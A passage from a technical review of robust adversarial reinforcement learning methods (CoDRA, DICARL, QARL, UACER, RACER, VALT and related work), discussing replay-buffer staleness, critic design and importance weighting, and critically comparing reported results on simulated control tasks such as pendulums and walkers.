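5. **Target networks.** Each moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards its current network.

None of these steps uses an importance ratio. $Q_1$ doesn't need one, for the same reason as the critic in action-robust DDPG. Old data is more of a problem for $Q_2$. The squared push in its target is exact, but $s'$ also depends on the protagonist's stored action, which is not an input to $Q_2$. $Q_2$'s estimate of later pushes therefore mixes the effects of the current protagonist with those of earlier versions.

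In the published tests, the buffer can hold a million transitions and training lasts 100,000 steps, so the buffer never discards old data. Uniform sampling draws a transition from the start of training about 760 times on average, one from the halfway point about 90 times, and one from step 90,000 about 13 times.

### What the gradients leave out

The full gradient of the log ratio for the protagonist has a second term, $-\nabla_\theta J_2/J_2$. The protagonist affects $J_2$ because it influences which states the adversary sees, and the adversary pushes harder in some states than in others. CoDRA omits this term because $Q_2(s, \nu(s))$ does not take the protagonist's action as an input. The omission probably helps, because the term would reward the protagonist for reaching states where the adversary pushes harder. But without it, the two players no longer follow exact gradients of one shared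 ratio, and CoDRA has no formal guarantee on the ratio it reaches.

CoDRA also replaces values at the start of an episode with averages over replayed states. The objective uses $J_1$ and $J_2$ from the starting state, where the pole is almost upright. The replay buffer also contains states from the middle of a fall, where the future cost is much higher. If these states raise $M_1$ by a larger factor than $M_2$, the implied penalty on a push is too high, and the adversary pushes less than it would under the exact ratio.

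The logarithm requires a positive total cost, so CoDRA's developers replaced the usual rewards in their test tasks with costs that cannot be negative. The 2025 quadrotor task would not meet this requirement as it stands, because it subtracts a fixed amount from the cost at every step to encourage the quadrotor to stay in the air.

### Two pendulums, twenty seeds

The CoDRA experiments used two MuJoCo tasks, InvertedPendulum and InvertedDoublePendulum, in which a cart must balance one pole or two linked poles. The adversary pushed sideways on the pole with a force of at most 2.5 in the single task, and on the upper pole with a force of at most 5 in the double task. In the double task only, an episode ended with a penalty of 10 if the tip fell to a height of 1 metre.

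Every method was trained for 100,000 steps from 20 random seeds. The five main baselines were plain DDPG, DDPG with randomised masses, RARL and the two action-robust games with $\alpha = 0.1$. The tests used the final policy from each run, without the learned adversary. One set of tests applied a constant sideways force to the pole throughout the episode, and the other changed the masses but applied no external force.

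On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest average cost at every force. At force 4 its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best baseline. CoDRA fell in 8 per cent of episodes at that force, while the five main baselines fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At force 6, which exceeded the training limit, CoDRA's cost was only marginally lower than RARL's (7.29 compared with 8.01), and CoDRA fell in 78 per cent of episodes.

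Without any force, CoDRA's cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of plain DDPG's. The gap is surprisingly large because DDPG had trained on exactly this undisturbed task. Many DDPG runs had probably not learned to balance well within 100,000 steps. Part of CoDRA's lead under force may therefore come from learning the basic task better, and longer training might narrow the lead.

CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of link masses. In the ninth, with the lower link at half its normal mass and the upper link at twice its normal mass, CoDRA's cost was 6.17 and the replacement game's was 1.65, a statistically significant difference.

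The methods ranked differently on the single pendulum. The table shows average discounted costs, where lower is better. The last column gives each method's worst result over 15 combinations of pole and cart mass.

| Method | No force | Force 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| DDPG, randomised masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| DDPG, random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
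| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Action-robust, replacement | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action-robust, mixing | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA's undisturbed cost was about three times RARL's, but its standard deviation across seeds was 3.92, twice its mean, so a few bad runs may account for the difference. CoDRA's results did not differ statistically significantly from the best baseline's in any of these three columns. Training with randomised masses gave the best result under changed masses, as expected, since its training range covered all the tested masses. The action-robust games did badly even without a disturbance, which fits the trouble Tessler and colleagues had with replacement on the same task.

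CoDRA's developers suggest that limiting the adversary helps most where an unlimited one would do most damage to training. RARL's results on the double pendulum do not fit this well, because RARL was the best baseline at forces 4 and 6 even though its adversary had no such limit. The fall penalty may be another explanation. A push just strong enough to topple the poles makes the cost jump, so CoDRA's adversary gains from pushing that hard but not from pushing harder. The cost has no such jump on the single pendulum. The experiments did not test either explanation.

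### What the comparison isolates

The RARL baseline differed from CoDRA in more than its objective. It alternated between the two policies, updating one for ten episodes while the other stayed fixed, whereas CoDRA updated both at every step. If each method made one update per step, RARL's protagonist received about half as many updates as CoDRA's. The baseline also used DDPG with a replay buffer, so it trained on stale transitions, which the original RARL avoided by using fresh data. The seven methods did not include a version of CoDRA with the same schedule but no normalisation, which would have shown what the ratio itself adds.

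The seventh method, DDPG with random forces, tested whether the adversary needs to learn at all, a question Pinto and colleagues had left open in 2017. At each step, a random force with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 acted on the same body as CoDRA's adversary. On the double pendulum, this method did better than all five main baselines from force 0 to force 2, but CoDRA did better still at every force. At force 2, the cost was 0.62 for CoDRA and 2.54 for random forces. Averaged over all nine mass combinations, however, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

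Random forces are also a weak substitute for a learned adversary in this test. They change direction from step to step and largely cancel out, while a learned adversary can keep pushing the pole in one direction, much like the constant test force. The strengths also differed on the single pendulum, where about 40 per cent of the random forces exceeded the learned adversary's limit.

These results measure how well training carries over to constant forces and changed masses. They do not estimate worst-case performance, because no one trained a new adversary against the finished policies. Unlike a constant force, a new adversary could respond to the protagonist by timing its pushes to the swing of the poles, and CoDRA might lose more or less performance than its baselines under such an attack.

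### Penalties and constraints compared

The explicit penalty from Lee and Lee did well in simulated quadrotor flights, though it too was tested without a retrained adversary. With random winds of up to 20 metres per second, the average distance from the target was about 0.22, against 0.35 to 0.37 for DDPG. But on one of the three flight paths, the ratio of cost to squared disturbance, which the penalty should keep low, was 140, against 77 for DDPG. The comparison also favoured the penalised method because the baselines had trained only with random winds of up to 5 metres per second, as stronger winds had prevented them from learning a reasonable policy.

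Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, constrained both players instead. Their method, DICARL, adds a network $F$ that plays the role of stored energy, and requires on average that

$$F(s') - F(s) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 \lVert w \rVert - \lVert r \rVert\right).$$

Control theorists call this a dissipation inequality. It limits how strongly a push can affect the reward signal $r$, with $\lambda$ as the maximum gain. Each player's objective includes a penalty equal to a fixed multiple of any violation, and both players train with PPO on fresh data.

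DICARL penalises an adversary that does too much damage per unit of push, which is almost the reverse of CoDRA's incentive to do the most damage per unit. In DICARL's published formula, a larger push loosens the constraint for a given change in state, so the designer still needs to set a maximum force. The supporting theorem requires $F$ to be non-negative and roughly proportional to the reward. The trained network instead fits an advantage estimate, which is negative whenever an action does worse than average, so the theorem does not cover that network.

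DICARL's measured gains over RARL varied by environment. Zhai and colleagues counted how many of 100 mass combinations a policy could handle with a failure rate below 2 per cent. Averaged over seeds, DICARL handled 44.1 on the double pendulum and RARL 40.6, while on Hopper DICARL handled 38.4 and RARL 20.4. When they raised the adversary's maximum force, RARL's performance on both pendulums collapsed at a lower force than DICARL's. On HalfCheetah, which is harder to destabilise, the maximum force made no significant difference.

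*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) formulates a dissipation inequality that a verification program, α,β-CROWN, can check over a bounded set of states and disturbances. The condition also requires the system to stay inside that set under every permitted disturbance. If the check succeeds, no adversary within those bounds can violate the condition, including one that a retrained-adversary test would have missed.

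## Separate critics and buffers: QARL, UACER and RACER

In QARL, UACER and RACER, three related methods from 2023 to 2026, each player runs its own SAC learner with its own critics and replay buffer. Each critic receives the state and its own player's action, but not the opponent's. By contrast, the critic in action-robust DDPG receives the executed action, and CoDRA's cost critic receives both players' actions. Like these three methods, RARL treated the opponent as part of the environment, but it discarded each batch after one update. QARL, UACER and RACER keep their data, so the protagonist's critic keeps learning from pushes that the current adversary might no longer choose.

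### A critic that cannot see the push

Suppose an episode lasts one step, and the reward is 0 if the adversary disturbs the robot and 1 otherwise. The adversary disturbs the robot 10 per cent of the time at first and 60 per cent of the time later. The buffer holds 1,000 transitions from each period:

| Period | Disturbed (reward 0) | Undisturbed (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old adversary | 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
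| Current adversary | 600 | 400 | 0.40 |
| Whole buffer | 700 | 1,300 | 0.65 |

A critic that does not take the disturbance as input learns the average value over the whole buffer, 0.65. The true value against the current adversary is 0.40, so the critic greatly overestimates how safe the protagonist is.

A joint critic avoids the error because it takes the disturbance as an input. It learns that a disturbed step is worth 0 and an undisturbed step is worth 1, which is true in both the old and the new data. The program then weights these two values by how often the current adversary produces each kind of step, which gives a current value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

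Importance ratios for the adversary's action also repair the old data, as in the bracing game. Here the weights are 0.6/0.1 = 6 for old disturbed transitions and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for old undisturbed ones, which brings the average of the old rewards to 0.40. The price is precision, because 100 of the 1,000 transitions now carry 60 per cent of the weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

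$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{100 \times 6^2 + 900 \times 0.44^2} \approx 265.$$

The old data are worth roughly 265 equally weighted transitions. This is only a rule of thumb, since the formula ignores the rewards.

The effective sample shrinks quickly when the adversary chooses continuous forces. Suppose the adversary draws a push with four components from a normal distribution, and training moves the mean of each component by one standard deviation. The expected effective sample is then about $1000/e^4$, or 18 transitions out of 1,000.

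### What longer returns require

The example has only one step. In a longer task, the correction depends on how many steps of reward the critic's target includes before it uses an estimate for the rest.

| Target | Critic that sees only its own player's action | Joint critic |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A ratio for the opponent's stored action | No ratio |
| Several steps | A ratio for the opponent's first action, and ratios for both players' later actions | Ratios for both players' later actions |

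One-step targets take their next actions from the current policies, so only the first step involves old actions. A target that sums several stored rewards also depends on both players' old actions in the later steps, and the ratios for all these actions are multiplied together.

Retrace and V-trace are two standard ways to keep such products from growing too large. Both were designed for a single learner, so in a two-player game each ratio has to be the product of the two players' ratios.

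Retrace limits each later ratio to at most 1, so their product can shrink but not grow. If the protagonist's policy hasn't changed, each undisturbed step from the old adversary has a ratio of 0.44, and after five such steps the weight is below 2 per cent. The target then extends little further ahead than a one-step target. With exact values and a joint critic, this limit affects how quickly the critic learns but not the value it reaches.

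V-trace estimates the value of a state, without an action as input, so it must also weight the first step, and limiting that ratio does change the answer. In the example, a limit of 1 reduces a disturbed transition's weight from 6 to 1, so the old data give 400/(100 + 400) = 0.80. This is the correct value against an adversary that disturbs the robot 20 per cent of the time, which is neither the old adversary nor the current one.

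None of these ratios corrects how often each state appears in the buffer. If the old adversary was weak, the buffer contains many states in which the robot is upright, whereas the current adversary may often leave it off balance. This mismatch affects a neural network, which shares its weights between states and so fits the common ones best, but not a table of values with a separate entry for each state. SAC also averages its policy updates over stored states. Correcting the mismatch requires either the product of all the ratios since the start of the episode or a separate estimate of how often the current players visit each state.

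### Replay among several learners

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli et al., 2017) tested two remedies for outdated replay data in the video game StarCraft. Teams of three or five cooperating soldiers fought equal teams run by the game's program. A separate learner controlled each soldier, and its critic used only that soldier's observations and actions. The data went out of date because the teammates were learning, just as it does when an adversary learns.

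The first remedy was to weight the critic's squared error by an importance ratio, the current probability of the teammates' actions divided by the probability stored with each transition. Foerster and colleagues kept the weights between 0.01 and 2 to reduce noise. Because this limit reduces the weight of 6 to 2 in the disturbance example, the old data give an estimate of 0.67 and the whole buffer gives 0.50. This is closer to the true 0.40 than the uncorrected 0.65, but still too high.

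The other remedy was an age label. The critic received two extra inputs, the training iteration number and the current exploration rate (how often the soldiers acted at random). In the example, a critic with such a label could learn 0.90 for the old period and 0.40 for the current one, and the program would use the value for the current label. All the data keep their full weight, but the critic has to extrapolate whenever the label is new.

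In networks without memory, age labels improved performance dramatically and ratios only slightly, and using both brought no further gain. The exploration rate fell from 100 to 2 per cent during training, which made the policies almost deterministic. Most ratios then became tiny, so only a few stored transitions contributed much. The ratios were also only approximate, because each soldier saw just part of the map.

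Recurrent networks, which can retain information from earlier observations, benefited less from either remedy, and not at all in the three-soldier game. They could often infer an episode's age from the teammates' behaviour. Even uncorrected replay did better than no replay in every test, so discarding old data is not necessarily safer.

Prioritised replay draws transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often, but Foerster and colleagues point out that it does not account for a changing environment. In the example, a critic that returns 0.65 has an error of 0.35 on every undisturbed transition, whether the old adversary or the current one produced it. The size of the error therefore does not distinguish outdated transitions from current ones.

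### QARL's random adversary

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, introduced QARL (quantal adversarial reinforcement learning). Its adversary starts out choosing its pushes partly at random and becomes more deliberate as training goes on. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; J(\pi, \nu) + \tau_\pi H(\pi) - \tau_\nu H(\nu),$$

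where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The temperatures $\tau_\pi$ and $\tau_\nu$ set how much each player gains from acting randomly. This is the same kind of damping that helps gradient updates converge in simple games.

The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who make mistakes. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player sometimes picks a worse action, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. For the adversary,

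$$\nu(b \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(s, b)}{\tau_\nu}\right),$$

where $Q(s,b)$ is the return that the protagonist can expect after push $b$. Suppose there are two possible pushes, and one lowers the return by 2 more than the other. The adversary picks the more harmful push 55 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, 88 per cent at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1. At an infinite temperature it pushes at random, and as the temperature approaches zero the game becomes the ordinary one.

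With continuous forces, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly. But SAC already trains a policy of this form, because it rewards randomness with a weight set by the temperature. QARL therefore uses one SAC learner for each player and controls the adversary's temperature from outside the learner.

### The temperature schedule

QARL draws the adversary's temperatures from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers. After collecting enough test episodes, it moves this distribution as close as it can to a target near zero, subject to two limits:

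- the protagonist's expected return must stay above a threshold, which is 5 on the task Hopper-Hop and 10 on the Walker tasks;
- the KL divergence between the new distribution and the previous one must not exceed 0.5.

On Hopper-Hop, the temperature fell while the return was above the threshold, and stayed level or rose again when the return dropped below it.

In the published settings, the mean temperature starts at 0.05 and has a target of 0.001. The KL limit allows the first update to reduce the mean to about 0.043. The starting temperature is far from the infinite temperature in the theory. At 0.05, if one push lowers the discounted return by 0.2 more than another, the adversary picks it 98 per cent of the time. Its choices are close to random only where the pushes have nearly the same effect, or where its critic has not yet learned the difference.

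QARL's temperature schedule does use an importance ratio to estimate the return under a proposed distribution. It takes test episodes from the previous distribution and weights each by the probability of its temperature under the proposed distribution divided by that under the previous one. This corrects for how the temperatures were chosen but doesn't affect how the critics use the adversary's old pushes.

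### QARL keeps its old data

Like RARL, QARL trains the two players in alternating phases. In each phase, it stores the new transitions in the buffer of the player that is learning.

QARL keeps the contents of its buffers between phases. The pseudocode from Reddi and colleagues creates both buffers before the first round and afterwards only adds to them. Training lasts 200 rounds, and each round has five episodes of up to 500 steps per player. A buffer receives at most 200 × 5 × 500 = 500,000 transitions and has room for a million, so nothing is overwritten. In the last round, a batch of 256 transitions contains on average about 230 that are more than 20 rounds old.

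A stored transition consists of the state, the learner's own action, the reward, the next state and the adversary's temperature. It leaves out the opponent's action and the probability of that action, so the buffer could not be used to train a joint critic or compute an importance ratio.

QARL's value functions and policies take the stored temperature as an input, and it partly indicates a transition's age because high temperatures mostly come from early rounds. But two transitions with the same temperature can come from quite different adversaries, because the adversary's network keeps changing. The temperature also no longer distinguishes old data from new once it has settled near zero. Reddi and colleagues include it to help the protagonist adapt to the adversary, and do not present it as a remedy for stale data.

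Keeping two separate buffers also wastes data. If a method already trains on data collected against old opponents, every transition that includes both players' actions could train both players.

### Tests of QARL

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with five other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, using ten seeds. All the methods used SAC for the protagonist. MixedNE-LD is a variant of RARL that adds noise to the gradient updates. CAT (curriculum adversarial training) raises the adversary's maximum force on a fixed schedule, while the force curriculum raises it using the automatic rule that QARL applies to temperature.

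The table shows the average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary. In the paper's graphs, "performance" means the return in the retrained-adversary test, and "robustness" means the return without an adversary when mass, friction or similar properties change.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
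| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |

QARL's advantage is mainly robustness to changed physics. Against newly trained adversaries, it barely beat plain SAC, which trains without an adversary. On Walker-Run, for example, the average return was 336 for QARL, 329 for SAC and 308 for RARL.

The force curriculum did surprisingly badly, given that it uses the same automatic rule as QARL. One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that QARL's partly random adversary can push at full strength from the start, so QARL's buffer contains strong pushes in all directions. Under the force curriculum, the early data contain only weak pushes, and the critics keep learning from these data after the adversary has become strong.

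Simpler temperature schedules also gave less robust policies than the automatic rule on the two tasks where Reddi and colleagues tried them, whether the temperature declined steadily or a single temperature was drawn per round. The KL limit needed some tuning. If it was too small, the adversary was still too random when training ended, and if it was too large, the adversary changed faster than the protagonist could adapt.

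In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while an adversary blew wind at it. RARL learned a poor policy. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor one leg on the ground and walk with the others, and it could still reach the goal in winds four times as strong as in training. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the same idea to navigation, with moving obstacles as the adversaries. It tested the policies in unfamiliar mazes and on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree GO1.

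### When two critics disagree

Like TD3, SAC normally trains two critics for each player and uses the lower estimate in the target to counteract overestimation. But if the critics return 8 and 12 for an action worth 10, the target uses 8. Such errors add up. At a discount factor of 0.99, if the next value used in every target is 0.1 too low, the critic's estimates eventually become 9.9 too low.

Adversarial training may widen the gap between the critics. The same action in the same state can lead to a good or a bad outcome depending on the adversary's push, which neither critic receives as input, and the two critics may average these outcomes differently. UACER and RACER both build on QARL and try to limit the resulting harm to training.

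Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, gave each player five critics. All five learn from the same target. For an action, UACER combines their estimates into

$$Q_E = \mu + c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_n = 0.85\,e^{-3n/N} + 0.15,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $n$ is the current round out of $N$. The coefficient $c_n$ starts close to 1 and ends at about 0.19. Suppose the critics return 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their average is 10 and their standard deviation 1.58, so UACER uses about 11.6 at the start of training and 10.3 at the end. Taking the lowest estimate, as SAC does with its two critics, would give 8.

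UACER is optimistic about actions on which the critics disagree, so the players try these actions more often early in training. The adversary is optimistic too, so it overestimates the damage from pushes whose effect is uncertain. To keep the critics from becoming alike, UACER gives them different random starting weights and varies the activation functions in their layers.

The accompanying theorem states that the error in $Q_E$ vanishes as the coefficient of the spread goes to zero. It assumes that each critic is correct on average, which is not true when the data are stale. An ensemble can reduce errors that differ between critics, but not an error they share. In the disturbance example, five critics trained on the whole buffer would all return about 0.65, so their spread would be close to zero and the combined estimate would be as wrong as a single critic's.

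UACER's pseudocode also never empties the buffers. Its stored transitions include both players' actions, unlike QARL's, so they contain the data needed for a joint critic. However, each critic uses only its own player's action.

The table shows the average return against a newly trained adversary over five seeds, with the best of the four adversarial baselines on each task.

| Task | UACER | Best baseline |
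|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 334.8 ± 6.9 | 111.4 ± 189.5 (QARL) |
| Walker-Run | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 257.7 ± 50.3 (RARL) |
| Hopper-Hop | 96.6 ± 17.5 | 15.2 ± 14.1 (MixedNE-LD) |
| Cheetah-Run | 312.6 ± 30.4 | 292.9 ± 42.1 (QARL) |

The gains are large on the first three tasks and small on Cheetah-Run. In tests with changed physics, replacing the optimistic rule with the lowest estimate hurt performance more than going back to two critics or making the critics less diverse. Performance stopped improving beyond about five critics. These results suggest that optimism is the most useful part of the method. They don't show whether it helps because of the adversary, since wider exploration might also help ordinary SAC on tasks where rewards are rare.

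### RACER's risk term

RACER is the method from the 2026 paper that plotted a walker's fallen states under an unrestricted adversary. To keep the adversary from knocking the walker over all the time, Wu and colleagues changed its reward from $-r$ to

$$-\big(r + R(s)\big),$$

where $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to losing control. On Walker-Run, it is a weighted sum of three quantities: how far the torso is below a height of 1.2, how far its uprightness is below 1, and how far its speed is above 2.

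For example, a walker that stands upright, moves at moderate speed and earns a reward of 0.6 has a risk of 0, so the adversary gets −0.6. A fallen walker might have a torso height of 0.5, an uprightness of 0.2 and a reward of 0. If every weight is 1, its risk is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 and the adversary gets −1.5. The adversary then does better if the walker stays on its feet, and could even gain by helping a fallen walker up. If every weight is 0.2, the adversary gets only −0.3 for the fall, so it still does better by knocking the walker over.

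The weights therefore determine whether the adversary attacks or protects the robot. Wu and colleagues write that the program learns the weights together with the policies, under a constraint, but they give no values for the weights.

The task is to run, but the speed term penalizes the adversary whenever the walker runs faster than 2. Unlike the other two terms, it gives the adversary an extra reason to slow the walker down. With the risk term, the two rewards no longer sum to zero, so the solution is not necessarily the best policy for the worst case.

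On Walker-Run, training against an adversary that eased off in risky states gave higher returns and less variation than training against one that ignored risk. An adversary that attacked harder in those states made training much less stable.

### The penalty on disagreement

RACER keeps SAC's two critics, $q_0$ and $q_1$, and their lower estimate in the target. It adds a penalty to the critics' loss,

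$$\lambda \; \text{mean}\left[\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S + \delta)}\right],$$

where $S$ is the average size of the critics' estimates, $\delta$ is a small constant and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. A stop-gradient on $S$ prevents the critics from lowering the penalty by inflating their estimates.

The penalty's relative weight depends on the scale of the values, although Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as approximately independent of that scale. If all values double, the penalty doubles while the ordinary squared error quadruples, so the penalty's relative weight halves.

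The penalty is also extremely weak. The two critics share one target, so the ordinary loss already pulls them together, and its pull is $2S/\lambda$ times as strong as the penalty's. A return of 260 over 500 steps on Walker-Run corresponds to a discounted value of about 50, which makes the ordinary pull about a million times as strong. At the largest $\lambda$ tested, 0.01, it is still 10,000 times as strong. If the program follows the published formula, the penalty can have little direct effect.

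The measured effect of $\lambda$ is correspondingly erratic. The table shows average returns under changed physics over five seeds.

| $\lambda$ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213.6 | 93.0 | 232.9 | 295.1 |
| 0.00001 | 238.5 | 67.0 | 231.9 | 293.5 |
| 0.0001 | 263.5 | 131.8 | 240.8 | 301.5 |
| 0.001 | 205.2 | 88.1 | 220.6 | 285.5 |
| 0.01 | 216.2 | 122.0 | 240.2 | 298.0 |

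A penalty weight of 0.0001 gave the best result on all four tasks. On every task, a weight of 0.001 was worse than no penalty, but 0.01 was better than none. A real effect of the penalty would probably vary more smoothly with the weight. The standard deviations on Walker-Run are between 46 and 56, so chance could account for much of the pattern there. Choosing the best weight from these results also makes RACER look better than it would on new seeds.

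During training, the estimates from RACER's critics differed less than those from QARL's. The risk term may explain this better than the penalty, since a walker that stays upright produces less varied data. Wu and colleagues found that removing either one reduced robustness, but they show this only in learning curves.

### RACER against newly trained adversaries

For the worst-case test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and continued training an adversary against it. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five seeds.

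| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no adversary in the test) | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 119.1 ± 159.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233.3 ± 41.5 | 135.0 ± 215.4 | 227.4 ± 54.1 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229.1 ± 23.9 | 144.0 ± 70.9 | 192.5 ± 14.1 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
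| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the spreads overlap widely. On Walker-Run it leads QARL by 46, but with five seeds each, a 95 per cent interval for that difference is about −22 to 114. On Hopper-Stand, RACER's standard deviation is as large as its average. On Cartpole-Balance, four methods score too close to the maximum of 500 to be ranked. The results also do not support the claim that RACER varies less between seeds, since CAT varied less on three of the four tasks.

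Wu and colleagues measured SAC without an adversary because its training does not include one, so the SAC row is not a worst-case result. But the worst-case test only needs a frozen protagonist, and Reddi and colleagues had trained new adversaries against SAC in the same way. Without a worst-case result for SAC, the table cannot show whether adversarial training improved worst-case performance.

The RACER paper's comparison omits UACER, although some of the same researchers developed both methods. The two papers report identical baseline figures for Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, which suggests that they used the same baseline runs. On those tasks UACER's averages, 342.0 and 312.6, are higher than RACER's. The RACER paper labels the figures after the ± as standard deviations, while the UACER paper by Wu and colleagues labels them as standard errors. If they are standard errors, the actual spread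 across the five seeds is more than twice as large. UACER's lead over QARL on Walker-Run is 4.2 times the standard error of that lead if the figures are standard deviations, but only 1.9 times if they are standard errors.

On Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, the QARL and RARL baselines also scored 14 to 25 per cent lower in the later papers than in QARL's original tests, even though the later papers used QARL's published code and settings. In the original tests, QARL averaged 336 on Walker-Run and 340 on Cheetah-Run, and RARL averaged 308 and 316. RACER's averages on both tasks are below RARL's original averages. The newly trained adversaries may have been stronger in the later work, or the difference may come from using five seeds instead of ten. The ranking of QARL, UACER and RACER remains uncertain until someone tests all the protagonists against equally trained adversaries.

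## An adversary computed from the agent's critic: VALT

The critics in QARL, UACER and RACER can be inaccurate on old data because they do not take the adversary's push as an input, even though it changes the outcome of an action. An adversary that only falsifies what the protagonist observes doesn't have to cause this problem. A false observation affects the simulator only through the action the protagonist takes in response, so the true state and the executed action are enough to predict the outcome, whichever version of the adversary was active. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) uses this property to build VALT (virtual alternative training), which computes the adversary from the protagonist's critic.

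### Adversaries that alter observations

The true state is $s$, but the protagonist receives a false observation $\tilde s$. Each number in $\tilde s$ may differ from the corresponding number in $s$ by at most $\epsilon$. In the usual test on Hopper, $\epsilon$ is 0.075 standard deviations of each sensor reading.

Errors this small can do damage in two ways. First, a neural network may react abruptly to a tiny change in its input, though training it to respond more smoothly helps. Second, even a smooth policy can make choices that depend on precise observations. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but a traveller who expects fog should take the wide one.

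*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addressed this second weakness with ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). Like RARL, ATLA trains each player on fresh data while the other is frozen. But the protagonist's task is harder than in RARL because different true states can produce the same observation, and it may need earlier observations to tell them apart. In a small grid world, an adversary that shifted the reported position by one cell repeatedly drove the normally optimal policy into a trap. A policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. ATLA therefore tends to work better with a recurrent network. On Ant, recurrent ATLA had a return of 716 under the strongest of six kinds of attack, compared with −872 for plain PPO. Adding a penalty that keeps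 the policy smooth raised ATLA's return to 3,765, so smoothing mattered more than the adversary on that task.

ATLA's adversary chooses one number for each sensor reading, or 111 numbers on Ant. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) made the search smaller with PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). For continuous control, a learned "director" picks a target action, which is only eight numbers on Ant. A gradient search then finds the permitted observation that brings the protagonist's action closest to the target. This search requires access to the protagonist's network, which ATLA's adversary does not need. The ATLA policy that had kept a return of 3,765 on Ant fell to 220 under PA-AD, which shows how much a worst-case score depends on the attacker. PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the protagonist and a PA-AD adversary, kept 2,986. ATLA's adversary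 is sometimes the stronger attack. Against plain PPO on HalfCheetah, it reduced the return to −660, while PA-AD reduced it to −356.

WocaR, a 2022 method from Liang and colleagues, trains a second critic instead of an adversary network. This critic's target uses the lowest value that any permitted false observation could cause at the next step, much as OA-TD3's extra critic does for altered actions. To find that value, WocaR calculates bounds on the actions the protagonist might take, then searches within them for the worst one. The protagonist's objective combines the ordinary and worst-case values. WocaR needs no additional simulation and works with PPO and with off-policy methods for discrete actions. But when Nakanishi and colleagues adapted it to SAC, training broke down on all four of their tasks as they increased $\epsilon$. They suspect this was because the protagonist's update contained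 no false observations, so the protagonist never learned to respond to them.

### Why replay misleads a learned observation adversary

ATLA's adversary learns from transitions that contain the true state, the adversary's change to the observation, the reward $-r$ and the next state. The reward and next state depend on how the protagonist reacted. Suppose Hopper stands upright and the adversary reports that it is leaning left. Early in training, the protagonist overcorrects and falls, but later it barely reacts. The old transition still records a fall, so an adversary trained on it would overestimate the effect of this false report.

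An importance ratio for the protagonist's action could correct the error, but such ratios usually add noise. ATLA instead collects fresh data for every adversary update, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation. For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues built SAC-PPO, a hybrid in which a SAC protagonist reuses stored data and a PPO adversary trains on fresh data. On HalfCheetah, the protagonist trained for 1 million steps and the adversary used another 5 million, in 2,441 batches of 2,048 steps.

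### The same value with the opposite sign

VALT's critic, $Q(s, a)$, takes the true state and the executed action. The value of presenting observation $\tilde s$ in state $s$ is then

$$V(s, \tilde s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\tilde s)}\left[Q(s, a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\right],$$

where the second term is SAC's bonus for randomness. The adversary, $\nu$, prefers observations with a low value, but pays a charge for departing from a fixed prior distribution $p$. The worst-case value of a state is

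$$V^*(s) = \min_\nu \left\{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s \sim \nu}\left[V(s, \tilde s)\right] + \tau D(\nu, p)\right\}.$$

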